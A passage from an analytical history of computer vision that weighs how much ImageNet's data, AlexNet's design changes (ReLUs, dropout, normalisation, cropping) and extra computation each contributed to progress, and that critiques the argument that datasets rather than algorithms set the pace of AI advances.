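The two winning systems worked in similar stages. A hand-written program first described thousands of small patches in each image, for example by the directions in which brightness changed. Each system then combined these descriptions into one long list of numbers. NEC's system did this by matching each patch to a few entries in a dictionary of typical patches, while the other used a Fisher vector, which records how the patches in an image differ from those in an average image. Finally, a support vector machine for each category learned a boundary between that category's lists and the rest.

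Only this last stage learned from the labels, whereas in a deep network the labels influence every layer. The hand-designed descriptions stayed the same however many labelled images the team had, which may explain why a dataset dozens of times larger than PASCAL's did not transform the results.

The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points, or about 9%, between 2010 and 2011. The organisers had replaced 321 of the categories, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the best result later published for the older methods on the 2010 images was 25.7%, so the improvement was real and about that small. In 2012, after the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, the Xerox team's error rate rose slightly to 27.1%.

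Eleven teams entered the ImageNet contest in 2010, but only four did in 2011. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right and the dataset was too much for most algorithms.

The AlexNet team later trained its deep network on the 2010 images and got an error rate of 17.0%, 11 points lower than NEC's. Both teams used the same training images and test, so the data cannot explain the gap, and ImageNet alone was not enough for a breakthrough.

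The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the network's design from that of the computation it used. NEC's system took about four days to train on three eight-core computers, which was not much less than AlexNet took on two GPUs. But the GPUs did far more arithmetic in that time.

### A contest in which the dataset grew

The main contest used the same training images from 2012 to 2014, but the winning error rate without outside data fell from 16.4% to 6.7%. Better use of those images must account for the improvement. The training set grew in another part of the contest, object detection, where programs have to find and outline every object in a picture. Their score, out of 100, rises with the number of objects they find and falls with false alarms.

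Russakovsky and colleagues used this growth to separate the effect of data from the effect of new methods. The steps are clearest in the University of Amsterdam's results.

| Amsterdam's method | Training images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2013 detection set | 22.6 |
| 2013 | Larger 2014 detection set | 26.3 |
| 2014 | Larger 2014 detection set | 32.0 |
| 2014 | 2014 detection set and images from the main contest | 35.4 |

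The two increases in data added 3.7 and 3.4 points, and the new method added 5.7. Amsterdam's 2013 method relied mainly on hand-designed descriptions, so such methods could benefit from more images, even if the sceptics thought otherwise.

Google won in 2014 with a score of 43.9, also using images from the main contest. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the rise of 21.3 points between the two winners largely to better algorithms. That seems right for the total, since Amsterdam's figures suggest that data contributed about 7 points, or a third. But data contributed more than the new method to Amsterdam's improvement. Google's gain also came partly from using a large network, so some of the improvement attributed to algorithms was due to compute.

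### How many images AlexNet needed

Researchers can test whether the dataset was necessary by training the same network on smaller parts of it. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016) does this with a close copy of AlexNet, using photographs shrunk to 128 pixels to save time. It measures accuracy as the share of test images for which the network's first guess was right.

| Training images | Accuracy |
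|---|---|
| 200,000 | 30.5% |
| 400,000 | 39.3% |
| 600,000 | 42.5% |
| 800,000 | 43.8% |
| 1.2 million | 47.1% |

Doubling the training set from 200,000 to 400,000 images added 8.8 points, but doubling it from 600,000 to 1.2 million added only 4.6.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many images AlexNet needed to win. On the 2010 test, AlexNet's first guess was wrong for 37.5% of the images, compared with 45.7% for the best older method, a margin of 8.2 points. In the table, cutting the training set to 400,000 images raises the small copy's error by 7.8 points. If AlexNet's error had risen by the same number of points, it would still have roughly matched the older method trained on all 1.2 million images. If its error had instead risen by the same percentage, about 300,000 images would have been enough.

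AlexNet could therefore probably have won with a quarter to a third of the contest's images, which is still at least 15 times as many as PASCAL had. The team might have needed fewer if it had adjusted the network to a smaller dataset. A task with fewer categories also needs fewer images, and the Swiss team set its CIFAR-10 records with only tens of thousands.

The same study lets us compare the effects of data and computation. Halving the number of feature detectors in each layer, which cuts the arithmetic to roughly a quarter, lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 41.6%. Halving the number of images lowered it to 42.5%. Using the same photographs at 224 pixels instead of 128 takes about three times the arithmetic and raised accuracy to 56.5%. A laboratory with all of ImageNet but a much slower computer would have lost at least as much accuracy as one with fast chips and half the images.

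Checking the labels was also worth the effort. When the researchers gave 32% of the 1.2 million images a wrong label at random, accuracy fell to 40.1%, about the same as with 400,000 correctly labelled images. The wrong labels cancelled the benefit of roughly the same number of correct ones. Real mistakes may do less harm because they are less random, as people confuse similar objects.

### What the network learned from the images

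By 2016, researchers often pre-trained a network on ImageNet's labelled images and then adjusted it to another task that had few labelled images. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) trained copies of AlexNet on different parts of ImageNet and then adjusted them to the PASCAL detection task.

With 1,000 images per category the network scored 58.3, with 500 it scored 57.0, and with 250 it scored 54.6. The other half of ImageNet was therefore worth only 1.3 points on PASCAL. With a total of 125,000 images, about a tenth of the contest set, the score was still about 50. A network that started from random weights and learned only from PASCAL's few thousand images scored 41.3, although that figure comes from another group's experiment. So the first tenth of the images provided about half of the total benefit:

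(50 − 41.3) / (58.3 − 41.3) ≈ 0.5

The labels did not need to be very precise either. When Huh and colleagues merged the 1,000 categories into 127 broad ones, without removing any images, the score fell only to 55.5. Leaving out every category that is also in PASCAL lowered it to 57.8. The network seems to have learned detectors for shapes and textures that are useful for almost any object, and it could learn many of them from any large and varied set of photographs.

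Huh and colleagues conclude that researchers may have overestimated how much data convolutional networks need. Their conclusion holds for learning general features, but less so for the contest itself, where accuracy kept rising steadily with more images. They tested only AlexNet and note that a deeper network might give a different result.

### From one million images to 300 million

An earlier experiment with 100 million photographs from Flickr, labelled with their users' tags, had brought no substantial improvement over ImageNet. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) attributed this mainly to the small networks used. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, they got a different result with a 101-layer network and JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong.

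After training on samples of 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, they adjusted each network to detect objects in everyday scenes. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images n:

score = a + b log₁₀ n

Under this formula, every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, b, so going from 10 million images to 100 million helps as much as going from 100 million to a billion. On this scale, the increase from PASCAL's 20,000 images to ImageNet's 1.2 million was as large as an increase from 1.2 million to 72 million. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that another group found the same pattern with photographs from Instagram.

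The experiment varied computation as well as data. Each network went through its own sample four times, so the one with 30 times as many images also trained for 30 times as long. The next table adds the number of images each network processed, counting repeats.

| Training set | Passes | Images processed | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million images | about 150 | 0.2 billion | 34.5 |
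| JFT sample, 30 million | 4 | 0.1 billion | 31.9 |
| JFT, 300 million | 1.3 | 0.4 billion | 35.0 |
| JFT, 300 million | 2.6 | 0.8 billion | 36.1 |
| JFT, 300 million | 4 | 1.2 billion | 36.8 |

Training on 30 million images with unreliable labels produced a worse network than training on ImageNet's 1.2 million carefully checked ones. A little more than one pass through all 300 million images produced a network only slightly better than the ImageNet one. Most of the remaining gain came from further training on the same 300 million images. The ImageNet network had already been through its images about 150 times, so more passes would probably have improved it little. As with Karpathy's digits, the extra images made it worthwhile to use more computation.

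The extra data also helped larger networks more. Replacing ImageNet with the 300 million images added 1.9 points for a network with 50 layers and 3 points for one with 152. Sun and colleagues point out that the largest standard dataset had stayed at about a million images for five years while networks and GPUs grew. They say better networks were no longer bringing large gains because ImageNet was too small for them. They also think their figures understate the value of data, because training took two months on 50 GPUs, which left them no time to look for the best settings.

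AlexNet gave an early sign that accuracy improves slowly with more data. Adding a layer and training the network on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images, twelve times as many as in the contest, before fine-tuning it for the contest reduced a single network's error rate from 18.2% to 16.6%, a relative reduction of about 9%.

A later Google experiment shows that the content of a dataset can matter as well as its size. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) compares networks of the same size trained on JFT-300M and on a version ten times larger. The network trained on the larger collection was already better before the other had finished its first pass through JFT-300M. Neither had yet seen an image twice, so both had learned from about the same number of different pictures. The advantage must have come from the pictures themselves or from their labels, which sorted the larger collection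 into about 30,000 categories instead of 18,000.

### The dataset as a public test

ImageNet served as both training data and a public test, and these uses have different requirements. AlexNet would probably have won with several hundred thousand training images. A convincing test needs images that no entrant has trained on, a task that the field considers important, and competitors who have tried their best.

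The ImageNet contest was a reliable test of competing methods. From 2011 the organisers kept the test labels secret, so nobody could tune a program to them. With 100,000 test images, chance could shift an error rate by only about half a percentage point. The best programs on the MNIST digits had differed by four or five images out of 10,000, a gap that chance could explain. The losing teams in 2012 included leading vision groups that had refined their methods on the same dataset.

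The contest also ranked programs by their errors alone, so a neural network could win even if it offered no insight, which a conference reviewer could treat as grounds for rejection. LeCun called the 2012 result "proof" when Krizhevsky presented it at a vision conference in Florence. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks.

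This kind of contest came from a change in how AI researchers judged progress. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this change using interviews, archives and computational analysis. Until the late 1980s, researchers relied on peer review and theoretical argument, much as other scientists do, and rival schools could not settle their disputes. After expensive projects disappointed the field's funders, the US government pushed researchers towards benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a numerical score. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for this approach.

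Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster computers, and "not because of any major intellectual advancement". This agrees with Hinton's later accounts. But interviews and publication records are better evidence of why researchers changed methods than of what made the networks accurate. Error fell from 2012 to 2014 with no new training images, which is hard to explain without better network designs.

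Their argument about incentives is stronger. A benchmark that measures only accuracy and sets no limit on computation favours methods that make fewer errors when given more chips and more images. If each team had been allowed only one ordinary processor for a week, support vector machines might well have won again in 2012. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other, since large networks are also too opaque for researchers to judge easily in other ways.

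Koch and Peterson add that such contests discourage exploration, because the safest way to publish is to make small improvements to a proven method. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites their finding that support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other approaches faded quickly from AI research around 2014. The contests of 2010 and 2011 fit the pattern of small improvements, since the leading teams refined support vector machines and gained a few points. Yet the same scoring rule let three researchers from outside mainstream computer vision overturn the field's consensus with one entry.

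## AlexNet and what each of its technical changes was worth

AlexNet, the entry that overturned the consensus, was a familiar kind of convolutional network with several changes. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton measured the effects of some changes one at a time, and other groups later rebuilt the network and tested more. Nearly all of these experiments used the same 1.2 million contest images, so they show how much design and computing power mattered when the labelled data stayed fixed.

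### The design

AlexNet has eight layers of weights, five convolutional and three fully connected. It receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer applies 96 feature detectors, each covering 11 by 11 pixels, at positions four pixels apart. The next four layers have 256, 384, 384 and 256 detectors, which cover smaller areas of the layer below. Pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers and keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a feature matters less. The next two layers are fully connected and have 4,096 units each, and every unit receives signals from every unit in the layer below. The last layer gives a score for each of the thousand categories.

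The layer sizes imply a very uneven split between weights and arithmetic.

| Part of the network | Weights | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Five convolutional layers | 2.3 million (4%) | 666 million (92%) |
| Three fully connected layers | 58.6 million (96%) | 59 million (8%) |

AlexNet's convolutional layers reuse each weight at 169 to 3,025 positions in the image, while its fully connected layers use each weight once. The convolutional layers therefore needed the fast chips, and the fully connected layers created most of the risk of overfitting. Krizhevsky trained the network on two GTX 580s, graphics cards that cost about $500 each at launch. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images.

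AlexNet inherited its convolutional layers, the pooling between them, the fully connected layers at the top, and learning everything from raw pixels by backpropagation from LeCun's networks. It differed from them in that it was larger, used ReLUs, dropout, response normalisation and overlapping pooling regions, and was split across two GPUs.

### One network or seven

AlexNet's best-known result, a top-5 error of 15.3%, came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Two of them had first been trained on the full labeled ImageNet collection. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also gives results for averages of fewer networks.

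| 2012 contest | Training images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.2 million | 18.2% |
| Five networks averaged | 1.2 million | 16.4% |
| The same five and two pre-trained ones | 15 million | 15.3% |
| Runner-up, several classifiers combined | 1.2 million | 26.2% |

The results page of ImageNet (2012) lists error rates of 16.4% and 15.3% for separate entries and marks the second as using extra training data. Russakovsky and colleagues use 16.4% when they compare the contest's winners over the years, and so does the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The usual comparison of 15.3% with 26.2% therefore overstates the networks' advantage on the same training images by about a percentage point. The fairest margin is probably the 9.8 points between 16.4% and 26.2%, since both entries combined several models.

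Averaging helps because networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes. The 1.8 points it gained came from compute, since it required five times as much computation but no new images or ideas. The result for a single network also includes averaging over ten patches of each test image, which lowered the error rate on the 2010 test images from 18.3% to 17.0%.

The best published top-5 error for older methods on the 2010 images was 25.7%, so a single network removed about a third of the errors. An AlexNet with one more layer made a similar improvement on a much harder version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, where its top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best older method.

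### What a gap on the same images can show

As with the 2010 images, the methods shared the same training data, so the gap can't come from that, but it may come from the network's extra computation as well as its design. The gap is also too large to be chance, since Russakovsky and colleagues calculate 99.9% confidence intervals for the error rates of 16.0 to 16.8% for the five networks and 25.7 to 26.7% for the runner-up. The organisers' analysis found that the winning entry did better than the runner-up on nearly all categories, so the gap wasn't due to a few unusual ones.

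Refining the older methods would probably not have closed the gap soon. The eight best entries based on Fisher vectors, the hand-designed image descriptions used by the previous year's winner, came from three teams and had error rates between 26.2% and 27.3%. Differences in features and in ways of combining classifiers changed the error rate among these entries by only about one percentage point, while the single network's error rate was eight points lower than the best of theirs.

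But the amount of data may still have mattered despite this gap, because a method may do better than others only when it has many images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, using a slightly modified AlexNet on Caltech-101, the small collection that predates ImageNet. When trained only on 30 images per category, or about 3,000 in all, the network classified 46.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 84.3% for the best older method. When it was first trained on ImageNet's labelled images, it reached 86.5%.

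The same kind of network therefore lost by 38 points with 3,000 images and won easily with 1.2 million. Zeiler and Fergus did not adapt their network to the small dataset, and a smaller network would probably have lost by less. Still, AlexNet needed a large dataset to beat its rivals in 2012, although they had the same one.

### The team's own measurements

The AlexNet team reported its measurements in several units, including top-1 error, the share of images for which the program's first guess is wrong.

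| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| ReLUs instead of hyperbolic tangents | a set training error six times sooner, on a small network |
| Larger network on two GPUs | top-1 error down 1.7 points, top-5 down 1.2 |
| Response normalisation | top-1 error down 1.4 points, top-5 down 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | top-1 error down 0.4 points, top-5 down 0.3 |
| Random colour changes in training images | top-1 error down more than 1 point |
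| Removing one middle layer | top-1 error up about 2 points |
| Cropping and mirroring | "substantial overfitting" without it, no error figure |
| Dropout | "substantial overfitting" without it, no error figure |

The two-GPU result reflects the effect of network size. The team compared AlexNet with a network that had half as many detectors in most convolutional layers and fitted on one GPU. The smaller network kept its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers at full size, so the team notes that the comparison understates the benefit of doubling the network. More hardware made the larger network practical, so this gain is also due to compute.

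Response normalisation makes neighbouring detectors compete. It divides a detector's output a by an amount that grows with the outputs of five detectors at the same position, including its own:

b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × Σa²)^0.75

A detector stands out more when it responds alone. If it outputs 100 and its four neighbours output 0, the result is 100 / 3^0.75 ≈ 44. If all five output 100, each result is only 100 / 7^0.75 ≈ 23.

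Pooling areas traditionally lay side by side, for example in squares of 2 by 2 positions. AlexNet used squares of 3 by 3 with centres only two positions apart, so they overlapped. The colour changes shifted the red, green and blue values of a whole image by a small random amount, along the directions in which ImageNet's colours vary most. This imitates a change in lighting, which does not affect what the object is.

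### Why the gains can't be added

Three of the changes have a reported effect on top-5 error, and the three figures add up to 2.7 points. AlexNet beat the older methods by 8.7 points on the 2010 images, so even if it were legitimate to add the figures, they would explain only about a third of the gap. Most of the gap must come from the basic convolutional design at this size and from the changes without a comparable figure, mainly ReLUs, dropout and cropping.

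The gains from individual changes can't be added together, because the effect of each change depends on what else the network contains. Zeiler and Fergus showed this by removing layers from an exact copy of AlexNet and training each reduced version from scratch.

| Layers removed | Top-5 error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | |
| 3 and 4 (convolutional) | 22.1% | 4.0 points |
| 6 and 7 (fully connected) | 22.4% | 4.3 points |
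| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 50.1% | 32.0 points |

Each pair of layers seems to be worth about 4 points when removed alone, but removing both pairs lowers accuracy by 32 points. The network needs a certain depth, and either pair can largely provide it when the other is missing. The Shapley value of each pair is about 16 points, four times the estimate from removing that pair alone from the finished network. The shallowest version also got 71% of its own training images wrong on the first guess, so it was failing to learn the task rather than overfitting.

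The value of later improvements also depended on the network. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, by Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas, combines four changes that need little or no extra computation: different units, a learned adjustment of colours, a mixture of two kinds of pooling, and a step size that shrinks steadily instead of in sudden drops. On a small copy of AlexNet, the separate gains add up to at least 6.5 points of accuracy, and the combination gained 5.9. With full-sized images, the combination gained 4.8 points. It gained 3.1 points for VGG, a deeper network from Oxford, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Google's GoogLeNet, whose designers had already tuned its complex structure carefully.

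### ReLUs as a substitute for faster chips

The team measured the sixfold speed-up from ReLUs on a four-layer convolutional network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They chose the best learning rate separately for each type of unit and counted the passes through the training data needed to reach 25% training error. The speed-up varied between network designs, but ReLUs always learned several times faster.

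If the same sixfold ratio applied to AlexNet, training with hyperbolic tangents would have taken about a month instead of five or six days. Using twelve GPUs instead of two could have made up for this, if the work had divided perfectly among them. Waiting for hardware to become six times faster would have taken about four years, at the rate of progress Schmidhuber estimates. An algorithmic change that speeds up training therefore has much the same effect as a faster chip, and a laboratory can use the time saved to train a larger network or make more passes over the data.

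This equivalence holds only if the slower network would eventually become as accurate. The team's test does not establish this, because it measured error on the training images. Mishkin and colleagues provide the missing comparison on photographs. They trained each version of a small AlexNet for the same number of steps, with and without batch normalisation, a 2015 method that shifts and rescales the signals within each small batch of images to give them a mean of zero and a standard spread. The figures are the share of images that the network classified correctly on its first guess.

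| Type of unit | Without batch normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 47.1% | 49.9% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 40.1% | 44.8% |
| Logistic | never began to learn | 47.5% |
| None (output equals input) | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Replacing hyperbolic tangents with ReLUs raised accuracy by 7 points. In the same series of experiments, a ReLU network trained on 400,000 images had an accuracy of 39.3%, so switching to ReLUs improved accuracy about as much as tripling the dataset. ReLUs had made no noticeable difference in Karpathy's small digit network. This contrast supports the expectation that ReLUs would matter more in a deeper network, where the error signal passes through more layers and can fade along the way.

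A network using the hyperbolic tangent did hardly better than one with no non-linear function. The latter could still learn something useful, probably because max pooling, which keeps the largest output in each pooling area, is itself non-linear.

The results also help to separate two faults on Hinton's list, the wrong non-linearity and badly chosen initial weights. Mishkin and colleagues initialized every network with a method that keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer, but the logistic network still failed. Good initial weights were therefore not enough to make logistic units work. However, all the networks seem to have used the same initial step size, and the logistic network might have learned with a step size chosen for logistic units.

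Batch normalisation made the logistic network perform slightly better than a ReLU network without the method. S-shaped functions could therefore give good results on photographs, provided that signals stayed the right size throughout training, not just at the start. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) report in *Batch Normalization* that their method let a leading image network reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. ReLUs were thus one of several possible solutions, and the one that researchers had in 2012.

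Later variants of the ReLU brought much smaller gains. The best one that needed a similar amount of computation reached 48.8%, and with batch normalisation the differences among the variants almost disappeared.

### Dropout and the layers it made usable

Dropout switches off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half, choosing at random again for each training image. A unit can't depend on another particular unit to correct its errors, because that unit is off half the time. When the trained network classifies a new image, all the units are active and their outputs are halved to compensate. The result is roughly an average over an enormous number of smaller networks that share their weights.

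The AlexNet paper has no error figure for dropout, but the team had published one a few months earlier. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) report that dropout lowered a single network's top-1 error on the 2010 images from 48.6% to 42.4%. The version without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, which overfitted badly without it, so the 6.2-point drop measures the joint effect of dropout and the layers it made usable. Hinton and colleagues explain the missing layers in an appendix, but the main text appears to compare the same network with and without dropout.

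The best older method had a top-1 error of 45.7% on the same images. This early network beat it, but would have lost without dropout and the two layers. Their effect was much larger than the one percent Hinton later remembered. His figure does match the result on CIFAR-10, where a similar change reduced the error rate from 16.6% to 15.6%.

Schmidhuber's claim that winning did not require dropout is probably right for the larger network the team had by the 2012 contest, though not for the version of a few months earlier. When Zeiler and Fergus removed layers 6 and 7 from their copy of AlexNet, they also removed its dropout, and the network's error rate of 22.4% was still almost four points better than the runner-up's.

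Dropout also added computation, roughly doubling the number of training steps AlexNet needed. Training the earlier network took four days with dropout and two without. ReLUs saved more time than dropout added. Dropout let the team use extra computation to get more out of a fixed set of images, which again makes it hard to divide the credit between algorithms and compute.

### Cropping and the older methods

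The random crops and mirror images added almost no training time, because the CPU prepared them while the GPUs worked on the previous batch. The team never published an error rate without them. A later experiment shows that the details of cropping mattered. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) trained a network much like AlexNet but took the crops from the whole photograph instead of its central square. Its error rate was 16.7%, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet. They attribute the difference mainly to the cropping, although their network also had fewer detectors and denser connections.

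Hand-designed methods can also use cropped and mirrored images, so part of AlexNet's advantage might have come from its rivals not using them. Chatfield and colleagues tested this on PASCAL, the older and smaller contest, which is scored out of 100.

| Method | Without cropping and mirroring | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Convolutional network | 77.0 | 79.9 |

Both methods gained nearly 3 points from augmentation, so the gap stayed at about 12. This is good evidence that the network's advantage did not depend on rival methods being trained without augmentation. But the methods had very different amounts of training data. The network had already learned its features from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, with cropping and mirroring throughout. The table varies augmentation only in the last stage, when a classifier learns PASCAL's categories, so it does not show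 how much cropping helped to train the network itself.

### Twelve times as many images

The winning entry included two networks pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection, which is the closest the 2012 work comes to testing the effect of more data. This pre-training lowered a single network's error rate by 1.6 percentage points.

The additional images account for only part of this improvement. The pre-trained networks also had a sixth convolutional layer, and removing a middle layer from AlexNet had raised top-1 error by about 2 points. Adding a layer would usually help less than removing one hurts, but the whole improvement was only 1.7 points (from 40.7% to 39.0%), so the extra layer could account for a good part of it. The pre-trained networks also needed more computation, since one pass through the full collection takes as many steps as twelve passes through the contest set.

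Other groups soon got the same improvement without extra images. Zeiler and Fergus visualized what AlexNet's detectors responded to and found that the first layer captured very coarse and very fine patterns but few in between. They reduced that layer's detectors from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and placed them two pixels apart instead of four.

| Single network | Training images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
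| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 18.2% |
| Crops from the whole photograph | 1.2 million | 16.7% |
| Smaller, closer detectors in the first layer | 1.2 million | 16.5% |
| Extra layer and pre-training | 15 million, then 1.2 million | 16.6% |

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network for 12 days on one GTX 580, about the same total GPU time as AlexNet's five to six days on two. An average of five such networks reached 15.3% error, matching AlexNet's contest result without the additional training photographs. In 2012, a modest redesign therefore reduced error about as much as a twelvefold increase in data.

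That does not make the original 1.2 million images less necessary. Most of the additional photographs showed things outside the contest's thousand categories, so they were less useful than more examples from those categories would have been. AlexNet may also have been too small to benefit fully from the extra images, as the later experiments with 300 million images suggest.

More computation still helped a great deal. Mishkin and colleagues doubled the number of detectors in each layer of their small AlexNet, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic, and accuracy rose from 47.1% to 53.3%, almost as large a gain as the one from ReLUs. Accuracy nearly stopped improving beyond about three times the original width. Chatfield and colleagues also found that designs using more computation did better on the contest images. Their fastest network trained for five days and had an error rate of 16.7%,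 while their slowest took three weeks and reached 13.1%.

### Which changes survived

Response normalisation was among the first changes to disappear. The AlexNet team credited it with 1.2 points and ranked it above overlapping pooling, but *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the VGG paper, reports no improvement from it in an 11-layer network, and the deeper VGG networks omit it. Its value may have depended on some other feature of AlexNet.

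VGG also returned to non-overlapping pooling. Mishkin and colleagues found it slightly better in their small AlexNet, at 48.4% against 47.1%, and attribute this to the larger output grid it left for the next layer. The AlexNet team had compared versions with grids of equal size, so the two results do not conflict. Zeiler and Fergus dropped the restricted connections between the two halves of the network, which had existed only because each GPU had limited memory.

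The large fully connected layers, which held nearly all of AlexNet's weights, lasted longer. VGG kept them, but GoogLeNet and ResNet, the contest winners of 2014 and 2015, averaged the outputs of their last convolutional layer instead. This removed much of the need for dropout. Ioffe and Szegedy found that batch normalisation also reduces overfitting and in some cases makes dropout unnecessary.

Later networks kept ReLUs or close variants of them, along with random cropping and mirroring. VGG's training added random changes of scale, which lowered the error further. Depth mattered even more in later networks than in AlexNet. VGG became more accurate as it grew from 11 to 19 layers, and several layers of small detectors did better than fewer layers of large ones. By 2017 the winning error rate in the contest had fallen to 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*. The deeper networks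 also needed much more computation. In 2016, Mishkin and colleagues left full-sized VGG out of their combined test because training it would have taken a month on a GPU.

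## The argument from dates that datasets, not algorithms, set the pace

The experiments on AlexNet measured the effect of each change within one system. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, looked for the cause of progress across several systems. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay on the website Edge, he calculated how long the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six famous AI advances had been available.

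| Advance | Main algorithm | Its age in years | Main dataset | Its age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats the chess champion Garry Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
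| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and other sources | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

NegaScout searches through possible moves. A mixture of experts learns how much weight to give each of several models. Q-learning estimates by trial and error how much future reward each action is likely to bring. Tokens are words, numbers and punctuation marks.

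Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets "might have been limiting factors in the advances". He suggested that the algorithms for many breakthroughs already exist in the literature, and that researchers only need large, high-quality datasets to find out which ones work. If so, putting datasets first might bring breakthroughs about ten times faster than algorithmic work alone. He presented all this as a hypothesis. Jack Morris later argued something similar less cautiously in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, which credits each of four big breakthroughs in language models to a new source of data.

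### Successes chosen in hindsight

Both essays start from successes, so they can show that a famous advance often followed a new dataset, but not how often a new dataset leads to an advance. Most datasets lead to nothing famous. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language, many of which never came into wide use. Only 1,935 of them, about half, had results from at least three different dates, according to a table reprinted in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026). With so many datasets appearing, any advance will usually come soon after one of them.

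The way researchers use benchmarks also makes the datasets look recent at the time of each advance. In the speech, GoogLeNet and Atari rows, the dataset supplied the test as well. No program can succeed on a test before it exists, and researchers usually move on to a harder test once programs have mastered the old one. If better algorithms were the only cause of progress, and each new test took three years to master, every advance would come three years after its dataset even though the datasets had contributed nothing.

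Something close to this happened with GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018. According to *Dynabench* (2021), GLUE's creators thought that solving it was beyond the methods of the time, but programs had nearly reached the maximum score within a year. The improvement came mainly from new networks pre-trained on other text, such as books and Wikipedia. A table like Wissner-Gross's could still list GLUE as a one-year-old dataset that had made the advance possible.

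This objection does not apply to chess, translation or *Jeopardy!*, because those contests were older than the datasets. Their datasets are even younger, at 2.3 years on average, but Watson's low figure depends on how Wissner-Gross dated its dataset.

### First ancestors and latest versions

Wissner-Gross dated each algorithm to its first publication, although the winning system used a later variant. But he dated Watson's dataset to its latest update. Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, in *Textual resource acquisition and engineering*, describe this dataset as a snapshot of Wikipedia from August 2010, combined with sources such as dictionaries, the Bible and the works of Shakespeare. Wikipedia began in 2001, so if the dataset were dated by its first version, as the algorithms were, its main part would be ten years old.

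If we date both the dataset and the algorithm by their latest versions, Watson's algorithm was new. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, more than two dozen scientists, engineers and programmers spent five years perfecting the system. The GoogLeNet row has the same problem. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, but GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014. The contest's training images had not changed since 2012, so the large improvement in those two years did not come from a new dataset.

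Chu-Carroll and colleagues also measured how much Watson gained from better methods and from more text. Watson first generated a list of possible answers to each question, and they counted how often the list included a correct one. With Wikipedia alone, an ordinary passage search found a correct answer for 64.7% of questions. Adding two search strategies that relied on an encyclopaedia article being about its title raised the figure to 77.1%. Expanding the text from 13 to 59 gigabytes then added 10.4 percentage points.

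The methods therefore added 12.4 points and the text 10.4, so neither was clearly the limiting factor. Some of the gain from the text came from rearranging it to suit the search. The team chose the additional sources carefully, because more text does not always help. In an earlier experiment by another group, a question-answering system needed more than 50 gigabytes of web pages to be more accurate than it was with a 3-gigabyte reference collection, and its accuracy fell above about 500 gigabytes.

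### Three doubtful entries

The speakers in the 1994 speech result were reading newspaper sentences aloud, and the machine made more errors than human listeners, so Wissner-Gross is wrong to describe it as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared recognisers with human listeners on several collections of recordings. On *Wall Street Journal* sentences from a 1994 evaluation, with and without added car noise, the machine's error rate was roughly ten times the listeners' rate of about 1%. In a separate test without noise, the average error rate was 12.6% for three good recognisers and 2.6% for native listeners.

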